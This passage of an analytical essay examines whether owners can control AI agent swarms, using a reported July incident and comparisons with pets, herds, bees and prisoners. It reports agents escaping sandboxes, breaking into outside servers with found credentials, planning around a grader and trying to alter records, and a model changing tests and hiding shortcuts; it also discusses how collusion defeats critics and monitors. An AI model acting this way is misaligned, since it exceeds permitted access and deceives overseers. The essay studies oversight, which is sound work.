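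If all these premises are true, the owners have the means of control and face no opponent. One weak premise doesn't necessarily defeat the argument, because very good isolation can make up for badly behaved agents, and vice versa. So it matters how well each premise holds, and for which kinds of swarm.

### The owners hold the machines

A swarm runs on computers that someone owns, using passwords that someone issued and electricity that someone pays for. The journalist Timothy B. Lee uses this to make a practical case that owners can keep control in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI, 2025). When he tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it asked his permission before running potentially harmful commands. He often didn't understand what a command was for, grew tired of approving them, and began giving blanket permission. He still had some protection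 because the agent could reach only the files in its working directory. Some other coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex, run each instance in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from everything else.

Security engineers use the term "principle of least privilege" for giving each worker access only to what the job needs. A company can apply this principle only loosely to its staff, because one employee does many jobs in a week and nobody can predict every file she will need. It can be much stricter with agents. It can make a fresh copy of an agent for each task, give it access only to what the task requires, and delete the copy if the result is bad.

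One reader of Understanding AI objected that a sandbox works only if the agent isn't capable enough to hack its way out. A year later, OpenAI's agents got out. OpenAI controlled the sandboxes, but it did not own the Hugging Face servers the agents broke into, and the credentials they found online belonged to strangers. A company that owns a system has the right to decide what the system may access, but flaws in everything connected to the system affect what it can access in practice.

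Defenders can reply that OpenAI had not followed the principle, since thousands of agents shared one login to one service. They are right, and this is a good reason not to treat the events of July as a refutation. But sealing each copy in its own sandbox also keeps the agents from becoming a swarm. Agents that work together need some channel between them, and most useful agents need some shared service, if only to fetch software. Isolation therefore works best when the agents have least to do with one another. An orchestrated swarm comes close to that if its agents report only to the orchestrator. A self-organised swarm needs channels that are much more open, and in an open population each owner can cut off only its own agents.

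### An agent has no aims of its own

The computer scientist Cal Newport tried to make the July attack seem less dramatic in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*. He started from the same loop of model and software that Schwab describes. On a long task, the prompts become cluttered, which can confuse the model. The program therefore asks the model for a larger step and starts a second loop, with a clean prompt, to carry out only that step. The second loop sends back its result without the details, and it can start further loops. Newport concluded that a swarm is better described as a "prompt management strategy".

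A swarm like this is shaped like a tree, with the user's goal at the root. Several readers pointed out that the July agents had no such root, and on September 1, 2026, Newport added a correction. He wrote that his description fitted the standard swarms in popular coding products, but that OpenAI had apparently run many hundreds of independent loops that did little or no delegating. He also relayed the observation that the model had been tuned for cooperation, so the messages between loops might have been somewhat expected. His account still describes orchestrated swarms well, but by his own correction it does not describe the self-organised swarm of July.

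Newport also warns against reading too much into what the agents wrote. A model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer, and a model trained on science fiction about rebellious machines may imitate it. These are good reasons not to treat an agent's remarks about hacking as a confession. But one of his readers replied that describing agents as having goals and beliefs is useful because it helps predict what they will do. For example, the agents probably would not have done much of what they did if they had not "believed" that a grader would look at their methods. An experimenter could test this by changing what the agents read about the grader, without deciding whether software can believe anything.

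The larger difficulty is that an agent with no aims of its own may still fail to do what its owner asked. Even Newport, who gives the most deflationary description of a swarm, doesn't think that unsupervised swarms are under control. He compares running thousands of prompts automatically to "an extended game of actuated telephone", in which the original goal almost certainly comes out garbled. He wants companies to stop such experiments and regulators to hold them liable for the damage.

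*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, traces the problem to training. Developers shape a model's behaviour by rewarding good results, not by writing it line by line, so they get whatever behaviour earned the rewards. The page's best example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2025, which sometimes cheated on coding tests without being asked to. Anthropic reported that it returned the expected values or changed the tests instead of solving the general problem. Users said it also hid some of these shortcuts, though that evidence is anecdotal.

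The example does not support the page's further prediction that more effective models will be more driven. But it does show that agents without malice will not necessarily do as they are told. Every swarm so far may well have lacked malice, but an owner needs obedience, which depends on what training has produced.

### Tool AI and the pressure to let it act

An owner could respond by taking away the agents' power to act. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed something like this in 2011 under the name "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the decision to the driver. He said that a tool and an agent both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, but the tool then explains the calculation to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that programmers could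 keep the calculation separate from the action in nearly all software.

By that definition, today's swarms consist of agents, because the software around each model carries out the actions specified in the model's output. People who call a swarm a tool usually mean only that it has an owner and a purpose. That leaves open whether owners could go back to Karnofsky's kind of tool, and whether they would keep using it.

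The AI risk researcher Stuart Armstrong doubted that the arrangement would be stable. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagines asking a very capable tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources its controller has. The tool is one of those resources, so for almost any goal, the best plan includes having the tool pursue the goal directly. This need not be explicit in the plan. The plan might be a complicated scheme with that side effect, or one that leads people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

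Commenters objected that a tool told to do one thing and stop has no reason to propose such a grand plan. They gave the example of Google Maps, which does not suggest a route to Timbuktu when someone asks for Tunbridge Wells. The reply was that making a tool stop after it suggests a plan does not limit what the plan contains. Participants in the discussion also conceded that nobody had shown how far the toy example applies to real systems. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* accepts the danger but argues that it is not a reason to give up work on tools, because people could also use almost any method for building safe systems to build harmful agents.

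People gave language models the power to act because it was useful, without any model having to recommend it. This is closer to what the essayist Gwern predicted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Part of his argument is economic. Users want a system that drives the car, makes the trade or does the repair, and advice is only a substitute. Keeping a person in the process also holds the machine back more as it improves. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if human checking takes up a fraction h of the original time for a job, then speeding up everything else can make the whole job at most 1/h times as fast. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, so the program can become at most twice as fast. If checking took a tenth of the time, the limit would be ten times.

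The rest of Gwern's argument is about intelligence. A system that can choose what to look at next learns more from the same effort. For example, a medical trial that adapts to early results can often finish with a fraction of the patients that a fixed design needs. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because an agent can choose to only give advice. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it covers only performance. An owner worried about control could draw the opposite conclusion from the same observation, since the agent's extra options include the ones that caused the trouble in July.

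Understanding AI has a good reply to the economic argument. AI agents may one day produce a perfect blueprint for a factory in five minutes, but building the factory will still take months or years, so by Amdahl's law, speeding up a week or a month of review would save little time overall. Banks and hospitals could already work faster with less oversight, but they choose not to because mistakes are so expensive.

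The reply works less well where the action itself is fast, as in trading, cybersecurity and combat. When a reader raised the case of a bodyguard, whose client would not want a review to slow him down, Understanding AI conceded that physical combat is one of the harder cases. Militaries will probably let automated systems make some tactical decisions, with bad consequences, while generals keep making the strategic ones.

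A swarm can stay close to Karnofsky's model when people examine what it produces, such as a proof or a blueprint, before anyone acts on it. Newport recommends this for cybersecurity, where he would have an expert talk with a model trained on hacking. One of his readers replied that approving each request doesn't scale, and that long-running agents can do things that closely supervised ones can't. Both may be right. This form of control is most burdensome for the companies with the most to gain from a swarm's speed.

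### Narrow services that check one another

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) questions whether anyone needs a general agent. Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He describes a world of "comprehensive AI services", each performing a task with a limited purpose, scope of action and budget. Together the services could do everything expected of a general agent, including developing new services.

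Drexler's main example is machine translation. Google's translation systems learned from enormous amounts of general text, and future ones could draw on deep knowledge of chemistry or history, but they only translate. So a system can have broad knowledge and still stick to a narrow task. He leaves open how many other tasks are like this.

Most swarms are narrow in a weaker sense than a translation system, which performs one task because its developers trained it for that task. An agent in a swarm is usually a general model whose instructions give it a narrow task, and in July those instructions did not keep the agents to their tasks.

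Drexler's case doesn't rest on every service being trustworthy. People can have services criticise one another's work, as long as the services don't collude. In a later essay, Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, restates his list of conditions that make collusion difficult:

- Many systems would have to take part, and a single defector could ruin the scheme.
- The systems have different histories and opposing objectives.
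- Messages can pass only through a few channels.
- Each system makes one-off decisions and sees little of what the others do.
- The systems don't share knowledge of the situation they are in.

Under the opposite conditions, collusion is easier. A calculation (not Drexler's) illustrates why differences between systems matter. Suppose 20 critics examine a plan with a hidden flaw, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If they act independently, the chance that all stay silent is 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1%. If they always react alike, the chance is 80% however many critics there are.

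Drexler argues that engineers have ordinary reasons to build systems this way. Competing proposals improve quality, critics catch mistakes, and a system with few internal connections avoids unwanted dependencies. He sketches a process where AI systems compete to propose and criticise plans, people choose among the plans with advice from other systems, and specialised agents carry out the chosen one in small steps. Other systems monitor progress and report to people.

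Some writers expect such checks to fail once the systems are much more capable than people. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* outlines the argument that good reasoners become more alike as they improve, because any given situation and goal has a best action. It treats this argument as plausible but unnecessary to the case for an alliance. A simple bargain might be enough, since two systems with different goals could each gain more by sharing the proceeds than by exposing each other. A defender of Drexler can answer that a bargain requires a way to reach an agreement and some confidence that nobody else will report it, and that designers can try to prevent both. Neither side has evidence from systems that capable.

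### When the agents are copies

The July swarm met almost none of Drexler's conditions. Nearly all the attackers were instances of one research model. They exchanged messages freely, acted over several days in view of one another, and used their message board to build a shared understanding of their situation. The only condition the swarm met was having many agents, which didn't help because the attack didn't need all of them to take part. Once some agents had broken into a Hugging Face server, the others could not undo the break-in by refusing to join.

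What happened in July therefore does not refute Drexler's argument, since he would have advised against nearly everything about the arrangement. His expectations about engineering practice look weaker. He called the conditions that favour collusion "unnecessary and often undesirable", but OpenAI had deliberately trained its research model to collaborate. Companies build swarms to get agents that cooperate and share what they find, and some of the qualities that make a swarm useful also make collusion easier.

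Copies of a model can also fail together without any agreement between them, because they share the same blind spots. A company that has a thousand copies check one another's work should treat their verdict as close to a single opinion. Models from a different company would be better critics, but they were probably trained on much of the same text, so the owner would still have to measure how independent they are.

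Drexler's premise is most plausible for an orchestrated swarm whose designers use different models to propose and criticise, and decide which agents can communicate. It gives little support to the claim that owners can control a self-organised swarm of copies. An open population is harder to judge because its agents have competing owners, which helps, but many of those owners may rent the same few models.

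### People already run organisations of thousands

Managers have long had to control staff they can't watch, such as delivery drivers. Understanding AI treats supervising AI agents as a new case of this problem. Any employee may pursue goals other than the employer's, and organisations have developed ways to limit the damage.

Software companies keep every earlier version of their code so they can undo changes. They run automatic tests, have an experienced developer review the work, and may release it to 1% of users first. Factory work, court filings and clinical studies go through a similar sequence, in which someone writes a proposal and others review it before anyone carries it out. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, showed in 2024 that several models could deceive their users when given conflicting goals. The article applies the same reasoning to such scheming, since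 companies have always employed some people with ulterior motives.

Some of these techniques should work better on agents than on staff. A company can put an agent through the same temptation a thousand times and record everything the agent reads and writes, which it can't do with job applicants or employees.

The comparison leaves out much of what restrains employees between reviews. Employees want their pay, and they fear dismissal and prison. A fraud involving fifty people is hard to keep secret because any one of them may confess. One of Newport's readers argued that engineers at AI companies who could ship malicious code to millions of users have a strong reason not to, because they want to stay out of prison, and that nothing similar restrains a bot. Deleting an agent is a poor substitute for punishment, since some of the July agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end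 their runs.

Employees also share interests with people outside the company. A clerk who learns that his employer is polluting the local river may well drink its water. An agent has no such stake unless training has produced something that works like one.

Developers can reward agents for refusing improper requests and for reporting other agents, and such training might shape behaviour more directly than a salary does. This is the best answer to the objection, but it depends on whether the training works, and the comparison with human organisations is not evidence that it does. The law can punish the company that runs the agents, which gives the company a good reason to supervise them but no new way of doing so.

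Reviewers have weaknesses too. One reader of Understanding AI pointed out that people defer to experts, and that workers who keep hearing about a superhuman AI will defer to it as well. The reply was that some lawyers got into serious trouble for filing AI-written briefs without checking them, and the profession learned from it. Such feedback works when mistakes come to light before they do too much harm, but it is less reassuring when a single mistake could be very large. Another reader doubted that anyone could review the work of a superintelligent system without using other agents. If so, human review depends on the reviewing agents being independent, which copies of the same model are unlikely to be.

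The comparison with organisations works well for an orchestrated swarm that delivers finished work for inspection, but it is less informative about what agents do along the way. The July agents broke into Hugging Face while working on their tasks, long before anyone reviewing their final answers would have seen anything.

### Earlier technologies came under control

The last premise draws on the history of earlier technologies. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, says that new technologies such as television and the internet always bring some significant danger, and that people need to find out who has access to them, see what those users do with them and set "regulatory confines". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the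 argument much more fully in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI with electricity and the internet, whose effects spread slowly because organisations had to change how they worked. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, which would give people time to develop safeguards.

CBS News also quotes Matt Chessen, a technical expert at the research organisation RAND, who thinks swarms have already outpaced people's ability to monitor, supervise and evaluate them. Both he and Rob Lee could be right, because Chessen is talking about what operators can do today and Lee about what societies can manage over time. A society can learn to live with a technology even while some operators lose control of particular machines. Regulators and engineers made the internet far safer, for example, but computer viruses still exist.

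Slow adoption also protects people only from the risks of using a product themselves. The July attack on Hugging Face came out of OpenAI's own tests and relied mostly on a research model that no customer could use. History gives some reason to expect better rules and safer practice, whatever form swarms take, but it is not evidence that the owner of a particular swarm can control it this year.

### What a developer would have to show

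A developer could test most of these premises before relying on them. To test isolation, it could have its most capable agents try to escape their sandboxes, with their usual refusals switched off and with permission to share what they learn. It would also need a complete list of the services and credentials that any agent can reach. To test obedience, it could set impossible tasks and count how often the agents report failure instead of looking for a forbidden workaround.

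A developer can also measure how independent two critics are by planting flaws in a set of plans. Suppose each critic misses 10% of the flaws. If the critics are independent, about 1% of the flaws should get past both. If 8% get past both, the second critic adds very little. The developer could test human reviewers by slipping known errors into their ordinary work, at the usual speed and volume, and counting how many they catch.

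A company could run all of these tests today on an orchestrated swarm, and good results would be a solid reason to call that swarm controllable for that job. A self-organised swarm is harder to test because nobody fixes its division of labour in advance. The developer would have to test the whole group at its planned size and for as long as it is meant to run.

No developer has all the agents in an open population, so none can run such a test. The owner of a purchasing agent can show something narrower, such as how much money the agent could spend and what it could sign or reveal before someone noticed and cut it off.

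## Comparisons with pets, herds, hives and prisoners

Where nobody has run such tests, people tend to judge swarms by comparing them with something familiar. The most reassuring comparison is with pets. A horse is far stronger than its rider, and a big dog could badly injure the child who walks it. Both act on their own, yet many people live with them and mostly come to no harm. By this argument, people can live with autonomous AI too.

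The argument refutes the claim that people can never control something that is stronger than they are and makes its own decisions. To show that they can control a swarm, it would also have to show that whatever keeps a dog in check, or some substitute, works on a swarm.

### What keeps a dog in check

People have bred dogs for more than ten thousand years and have mostly kept the ones they could live with. Training an AI model is also a kind of selection, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns rewards, but it is much faster. Fast selection can still produce tame animals. In an experiment that began in Siberia in 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes for tameness, and within ten generations some of them whined for attention and licked their keepers. OpenAI, by contrast, trained the research model behind most of the July attack for persistence and collaboration. Dog breeders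 have also seen how earlier generations behaved over whole lifetimes in ordinary homes, while AI companies replace their models every few months.

The comparison with pets is more accurate when it comes to dependence on the owner. A dog needs its owner for food, and an agent needs computers and electricity. But an agent can use any computer it can get into, which weakens the comparison. The July agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers and stored files in an outside account. This made them much less than completely dependent on OpenAI, though they were still far from able to survive without it.

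A garden fence holds a dog because the dog doesn't study the fence, share what it learns with other dogs and come back with a plan. The July agents did roughly that. This is where the comparison with pets is weakest, because owners rely on being smarter than their animals when other precautions fail.

A dog also gives warning by growling, stiffening or flattening its ears, and most owners learn to recognise the signs. An agent's written reasoning can be much more informative than a growl, but it isn't always a faithful account, and a thousand agents produce far more of it than anyone can read. Some of the July agents also looked for ways to alter the record.

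AI agents can also multiply much faster than dogs. A dog is pregnant for about nine weeks, and her puppies take a year or more to grow up, whereas a company can start a thousand more copies of an agent almost at once. An agent with the right permissions can also start others. A fault in the model is present in every copy, whereas training one dog badly affects only that dog.

Finally, the owner of a dog that bites may have to pay for the damage. This liability is the most useful part of the comparison, and people have had a very long time to work out its details.

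### Darling on animals and responsibility

The best version of the animal comparison is in *The New Breed* (Darling, 2022; first published in 2021). Kate Darling, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studies how people relate to robots. She thinks that comparing robots with humans leads to "false determinism", in which people assume that robots will inevitably take over jobs and friendships, and so overlook their own choices about how to design and use the machines.

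Darling proposes animals as a better comparison. Like robots, animals sense, make decisions, act and learn, and they perceive the world differently from people. For thousands of years, animals have helped people do things they couldn't do alone. Oxen ploughed fields, pigeons carried messages and dolphins found underwater mines. In another of her examples, armies set pigs on fire and released them to ward off elephants, which shows that an animal can be useful even to people who have no control over it.

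Darling calls the comparison between robots and animals a thought exercise and does not claim that they are the same. She writes that robots suffer no more than a kitchen blender does. She also wrote that animals handle unanticipated situations more easily than any machine. That was reasonable in 2021, but it does not accurately describe the agents of 2026, which repeatedly got past unexpected obstacles in July.

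Darling's comparison of robots to animals is most useful on liability. In an interview with InsideHook, she recalled that people in the 15th century put animals on trial, and even gave them attorneys, because they believed animals were morally accountable. Courts stopped because an animal can't bear human responsibility. Darling sees the same mistake in a 2016 proposal by a European Parliament committee to create a legal status that would have made robots, rather than their creators, liable for harm. A review of her book *The New Breed* adds that blame may be easier to assign for robots than for animals, because people create and train robots.

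According to SoBrief, a website that summarises books, Darling describes ancient laws that held the owner of a goring ox accountable if he knew it was dangerous. In the July attack, the alarm of late June would matter a great deal under such a rule, since OpenAI let the run continue after it. SoBrief also reports that the law was stricter in crowded English cities, where people had to fence in their livestock, than in the American West, where landowners had to fence it out. The Hugging Face users who left passwords exposed were like landowners with poor fences, but the internet is more like a crowded city than the open West, so it seems fairer to put the main burden on whoever releases the agents.

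These rules work best when an injured person can tell whose ox it was. In an open population, a loss might result from a chain of deals among ten owners' agents, even though no agent did anything forbidden. Compensation is also little help if the harm is too large for anyone to repair.

### One dog and a flock of sheep

Pets are also a poor model of a swarm because most owners have only a few. A herd is a closer model. Chin and colleagues gave the example of a shepherd who controls a flock without commanding each sheep, and researchers have worked out how this can happen.

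In their computer model, Strömbom, Mann and colleagues (2014), in *Solving the shepherding problem*, give every sheep the same simple behaviour. A sheep more than 65 metres from the dog grazes and hardly moves. When the dog comes closer, the sheep takes a one-metre step in a direction that combines several influences:

new direction = 0.5 × previous direction + 1.05 × towards its neighbours + 2 × away from any sheep within two metres + 1 × away from the dog + a small random error

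The numbers set the relative strength of each influence. A frightened sheep is drawn to its neighbours slightly more strongly than it is driven away from the dog, so the flock packs together when the dog approaches.

The simulated dog switches between two rules, which the researchers call collecting and driving. If any sheep has strayed too far from the centre of the flock, the dog collects it by running to a point behind it and pushing it back. Otherwise, the dog drives the whole flock towards the target from behind. With N sheep, "too far" means more than 2 × N^(2/3) metres, or about 43 metres for a flock of 100. The dog also stops whenever it gets within six metres of a sheep, because coming too close splits the flock. It weaves from side to side behind the flock, as real sheepdogs do. Nobody programmed this weaving, which results from switching between the two rules.

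To check the model, the team fitted satellite trackers to 46 merino sheep and a trained farm dog. The dog's usual distance from the flock and the time it spent following each rule were close to those in the simulations. The evidence is thin, with only three trials and one experienced dog, but it suggests that real herding works roughly this way.

The dog needs to see where the sheep are, and the sheep need to respond to it consistently and pay attention to enough of the flock. The dog doesn't need to give orders or know what any sheep is thinking. In the simulations, it always succeeded when each sheep was drawn to at least 53% of the others. When sheep responded to only a few neighbours, large flocks broke into separate groups and the dog usually failed. A simulated dog that dealt with the nearest 20 sheep at a time brought in an entire flock of 201 in 56 of 100 runs. When it failed, it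 had typically got stuck between two clusters.

Collecting stray sheep is most like noticing that an agent in a swarm has drifted from its task and bringing it back. Driving the flock is like giving the whole swarm a new goal, as OpenAI's staff did when they moved agents to the Navier–Stokes problem. Both are harder with agents than with sheep. Someone has to examine an agent's work to see that it has drifted, while anyone can see that a sheep has wandered off.

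The sheep also never learn what the dog is trying to do, whereas the July agents studied the grader they expected and planned around it. A flock that did this would soon escape the dog's control, even if the sheep stayed timid. Shepherding is therefore a fair model of a swarm whose agents react to instructions, budgets and permissions in known ways, but a bad model of one whose agents treat those controls as obstacles.

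Strömbom and colleagues also give a reason to be careful about cutting the links between agents, a popular safeguard that makes it harder for them to collude. If swarms resemble flocks in this respect, cutting links may also make them harder to steer as a group, because a correction that reaches one agent no longer spreads to the rest. A model of sheep is not enough to settle this, but an operator could measure the effect.

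### A few animals that know the way

Members of a group can also steer it from inside. Many animals travel in groups where only a few know the route, and the others may be unable to tell which ones do. In *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move* (2005), Couzin, Krause and colleagues used another simple model to show how those few can still lead.

Each simulated animal avoids bumping into its neighbours and otherwise moves towards them and in the direction they are going. A few informed animals also have a preferred direction, which they add to this social response with a weight ω. If ω is zero, they just follow the group. If it is above 1, their preferred direction influences them more than their neighbours do. The other animals have no preferred direction and don't know that any animal has one.

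The informed animals led the group without signalling, and larger groups needed a smaller proportion of them. According to the paper, about 5% of the bees in a honeybee swarm can guide it to a new nest. In groups of 50 with five informed members, leading harder (a higher ω) made the group more accurate but also more likely to break up.

The researchers then gave two sets of leaders different preferred directions. The group moved in the average direction when the two were close together, but when they were far apart it chose one, usually the one more leaders preferred. A majority of six leaders to five could decide the course of a group of 100.

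A swarm's owner might place a few trusted agents in a group of thousands and let the others follow. But under the same model, an intruder's agents, or a few agents that have gone wrong, could lead the group equally well. The July attack looks a little like this, since most of the agents established on the message board joined in only after one of them had broken into a Hugging Face server.

The followers in the model are easy to lead because they have no preferred direction of their own. The July agents had their own tasks, and most of those that joined were stuck on the same kind of problem. A few trusted agents urging them to report failure would have been working against a strong preference that nearly all of them shared. Couzin and colleagues give no reason to expect a minority to win in that case. Agents also exchange reasons, not just directions, so a planted leader might have to persuade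 the others. Mathematically, how far a few members can steer a network depends on more than their number.

### Owls, tiger cubs and bees

Other writers use animals to make the opposite point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens his 2014 book *Superintelligence* with a fable about sparrows who decide that an owl would make a useful servant. One sparrow suggests learning to tame owls before bringing one home. The others reply that finding an owl egg will be hard enough, and set off to look for one. The few who stay behind find it difficult to work on taming without an owl to practise on.

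The fable supports the point that if a mistake with the first owl could be fatal, the sparrows need a way to control it before it grows up. That reasoning doesn't depend on anything peculiar to birds. The fable is less convincing as a prediction, because owls already eat sparrows and so the reader expects a bad ending. Other pairs of species get along. People could wipe out honeybees, for example, but look after them because they pollinate crops. AI developers also have plenty of agents to practise on, whereas the sparrows had no owl, but methods that work on today's agents may not work on much more capable ones.

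Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, compares AI to a tiger cub. In an April 2025 interview, reported in Nolan's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he said that anyone raising a cub should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. He said this was the best way to understand the situation emotionally. He also put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20%, but called that a "wild guess".

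The comparison is useful in showing that good behaviour from something weak is poor evidence of how it will behave when it is strong. This applies to swarms as well as single models, since ten agents may behave well partly because they can do little. But people know what tiger cubs become because they have seen adult tigers, and nobody has seen what AI agents will become. A cub also grows on its own, whereas a deployed model's owner has to decide to replace it with a new model or add more copies, and someone could postpone either decision.

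David Scott Krueger, an AI safety researcher and founder of Evitable, which campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, compares a swarm to a colony of bees. He told CBS News that bees all work for the benefit of the hive and may be better viewed as having a single mind. The comparison rightly focuses on the group rather than its individual members. Bees divide up tasks without orders from the queen, so studying one bee reveals little about what the colony will do, and removing a few workers hardly affects it.

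The idea of a single mind fits the July agents less well. Worker bees are close relatives and mostly don't reproduce, so natural selection has favored workers that serve the colony. The July agents had separate tasks and scores, and at least one withdrew from a risky experiment to protect its own result. Bees are also an odd choice for a warning, because people have kept them for thousands of years. Beekeepers manage them with smoke, boxes and the timing of the seasons, without giving them orders. Colonies still sometimes fly off, but the beekeeper usually loses only some honey.

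### Prisoners, teenagers and tribes

Krueger also compares the agents to prison inmates whose handcuffs have come off, which makes it easier for them to cooperate and to contact allies outside. He likens removing the handcuffs to switching off the models' usual safeguards, as OpenAI had done for the July tests. The tests therefore show what the agents can do, but not how often they would do it with the safeguards on. OpenAI's preliminary experiments with the setup it uses for ChatGPT suggest that the safeguards make a large difference.

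But prisoners want to escape even while they are restrained, and nothing in the July records shows that the agents started with such a wish. They left their sandboxes to try to complete tasks that OpenAI had given them, many of which were impossible. A prison governor can do little about inmates' desire to leave, whereas a developer can change agents' tasks and training. People who think of agents as prisoners may therefore put too much effort into containing them and too little into addressing their reasons for leaving.

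Teenagers are a gentler comparison. Parents give them more freedom as they show better judgment, and accept some mistakes along the way. Operators could similarly give agents a small budget and few permissions, and extend both after a good record. This works for teenagers partly because the person who earned the trust is the one who gets the freedom. With agents, the record may belong to an earlier model, or to agents that worked alone and are now about to work in a group of a thousand. Teenagers also remember their mistakes, while a new copy of an agent knows about an earlier failure only if somebody changes its training or instructions. Parents can expect most teenagers to mature with time, but operators can't assume that agents will.

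Human groups may be the closest comparison for cooperating agents. Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026) reports that groups of agents behave more noticeably like human teams as they take on tasks that require cooperation. Michael Morris goes further in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (2026), arguing that the July agents were a tribe, not a swarm. He uses "swarm" more narrowly than most writers on AI, to mean a group whose members respond only to their neighbours, like ants or starlings. Such a group is hard to destroy because it has no leader, but a few compromised members can lead it to disaster.

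In Morris's account, a tribe depends on shared knowledge. People first learned to copy their peers, which gave them norms. They then imitated those with prestige, which gave them ideals worth sacrificing for, and finally they kept up the ways of the past, which gave them institutions. Morris finds the same steps in July, in the agents' commands for holds and vetoes, their willingness to risk their own budgets, and their identity badges. He also thinks the agents were becoming conscious of themselves as a community.

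The norms and institutions are well documented, and they are a good reason to study what a group of agents has agreed on as well as what each agent was told. The other claims are doubtful. The sacrifices are weak evidence, since many of the volunteers already expected to fail. The models had also learned from human writing, where vetoes, signatures and appeals to the team are common, so they could have reused these customs without anything like the history that produced them in people. Describing a community as becoming conscious doesn't help predict what the agents will do.

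Morris's comparison also breaks down over memory. Members of a tribe carry its customs in their heads, so burning its records doesn't destroy the tribe. The July agents kept most of what they shared in files. OpenAI's repair of July 6 erased the first board, but new agents soon built another because the repair hadn't changed the training that made them likely to do so. A swarm's customs may therefore be easy to erase but much harder to keep from coming back.

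### When people are the pets

In the pet comparison, humans can also be the pets. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," he added.

Some researchers respond by trying to make sure such machines would be kind. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argues that kindness wouldn't be enough. He relies on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the affected people's interests, as those people judge them.

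Under this definition, a master who never interferes is still a master, because the power to interfere remains. A dog can roam the house only as long as its owner allows it. Citizens of a democracy live under a powerful government, but they can challenge its decisions and ultimately remove it. For Sparrow, people subject to power are free only if they can check it in this way.

One reply is that developers might build a machine that would never want to act against human interests. Sparrow answers that people would still be at its mercy as long as it had the power to harm them. They would be free only if it could not act against them, and he doubts that anyone could impose that limit on a superintelligence. Making its motives permanent would also be dangerous if its idea of human interests turned out to be wrong.

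Hinton's alternative is to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that a more intelligent being would look after a less intelligent one, as a mother does her baby (Fortune, 2025). On Sparrow's view, this would change the AI's motive but not its power over people. Babies are not free, and people accept this because babies grow up and run their own lives, which humanity would not do under a permanent superintelligence.

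Sparrow's argument is persuasive about what people would lose by becoming an AI's pets, but it doesn't show that they should always refuse, and he grants that it might sometimes be worth it. He also assumes a superintelligence that people can't restrain, and admits he struggles to judge how likely one is. Today's swarms are nowhere near that. But his reasoning explains why it matters whether people could stop a swarm even when it is doing exactly what they want. If they couldn't, they would be getting good results without being in control. Chin and colleagues' broader definition of control makes it much harder to say what would be wrong with that.

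### What a comparison can establish

A comparison is good evidence against a sweeping claim. One obedient horse shows that strength doesn't rule out control, and one beekeeper shows that people can manage a group without directing its members. Neither shows that people control a particular swarm of agents, because some animals, such as sheep, are easy to control and others, such as tigers, are not. Someone who compares the agents to sheep has already assumed that they will respond predictably, which is the point in dispute. Adding more comparisons doesn't help, since nobody knows how to count them or how much weight to give each.

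These comparisons are more useful for suggesting experiments. If owners are safe because dogs growl before they bite, a developer can measure how often an agent's record contains a warning before a forbidden action, and whether reviewers working at normal speed notice it in time. If dogs can move flocks because sheep respond reliably, the developer can change a swarm's goal partway through a task that the agents have good reason to finish, and count how many switch to the new goal. The developer can also test whether a few leaders can take over by placing a few agents with a different aim in groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 and counting how many others follow them.

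The results would hold for the model and group size the developer tested. People have come to trust dogs over thousands of years of living with them, and dogs changed slowly in that time. With swarms, each new model is partly different from the last, so experience with the old one may not apply.

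## How many agents one person can supervise

Somebody has to watch a swarm, and a person can look closely at only one thing at a time. Roboticists faced this problem long before language models could act. They call the number of robots one person can supervise effectively at once "fan-out", and Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall developed a simple formula for estimating it. The formula also applies to AI agents.

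### Time alone and time per check

Suppose a robot can safely work alone for a while before someone has to look at it, and each look takes a fixed time. While the robot works alone, the supervisor can check others. The number of checks that fit into the gap is the time alone divided by the time per check. Adding the first robot gives:

fan-out = (time alone ÷ time per check) + 1

If an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and each check takes 2 minutes, one person can supervise 20 ÷ 2 + 1 = 11 agents.

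About 1,200 agents used the message board in July. By the same formula, one person could supervise that many with two-minute checks only if each agent were safe alone for 1,199 × 2 minutes, or about 40 hours. A supervisor working a 40-hour week would check each agent once a week, and no one would watch the agents at night or on weekends. The July attack on Hugging Face moved much faster than these weekly checks.

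Even these numbers are too high, because the formula assumes that the supervisor is busy every minute and that agents never need help at the same time. If agents need help at random times, some have to queue. In the standard model of this queue, with checks that average two minutes, an agent waits an average of two minutes if the supervisor is busy half the time, but 18 minutes if the supervisor is busy 90% of the time. People also need time to recall what each agent was doing. If that takes three minutes, a two-minute check takes five, and the fan-out in the first example drops from 11 to 5.

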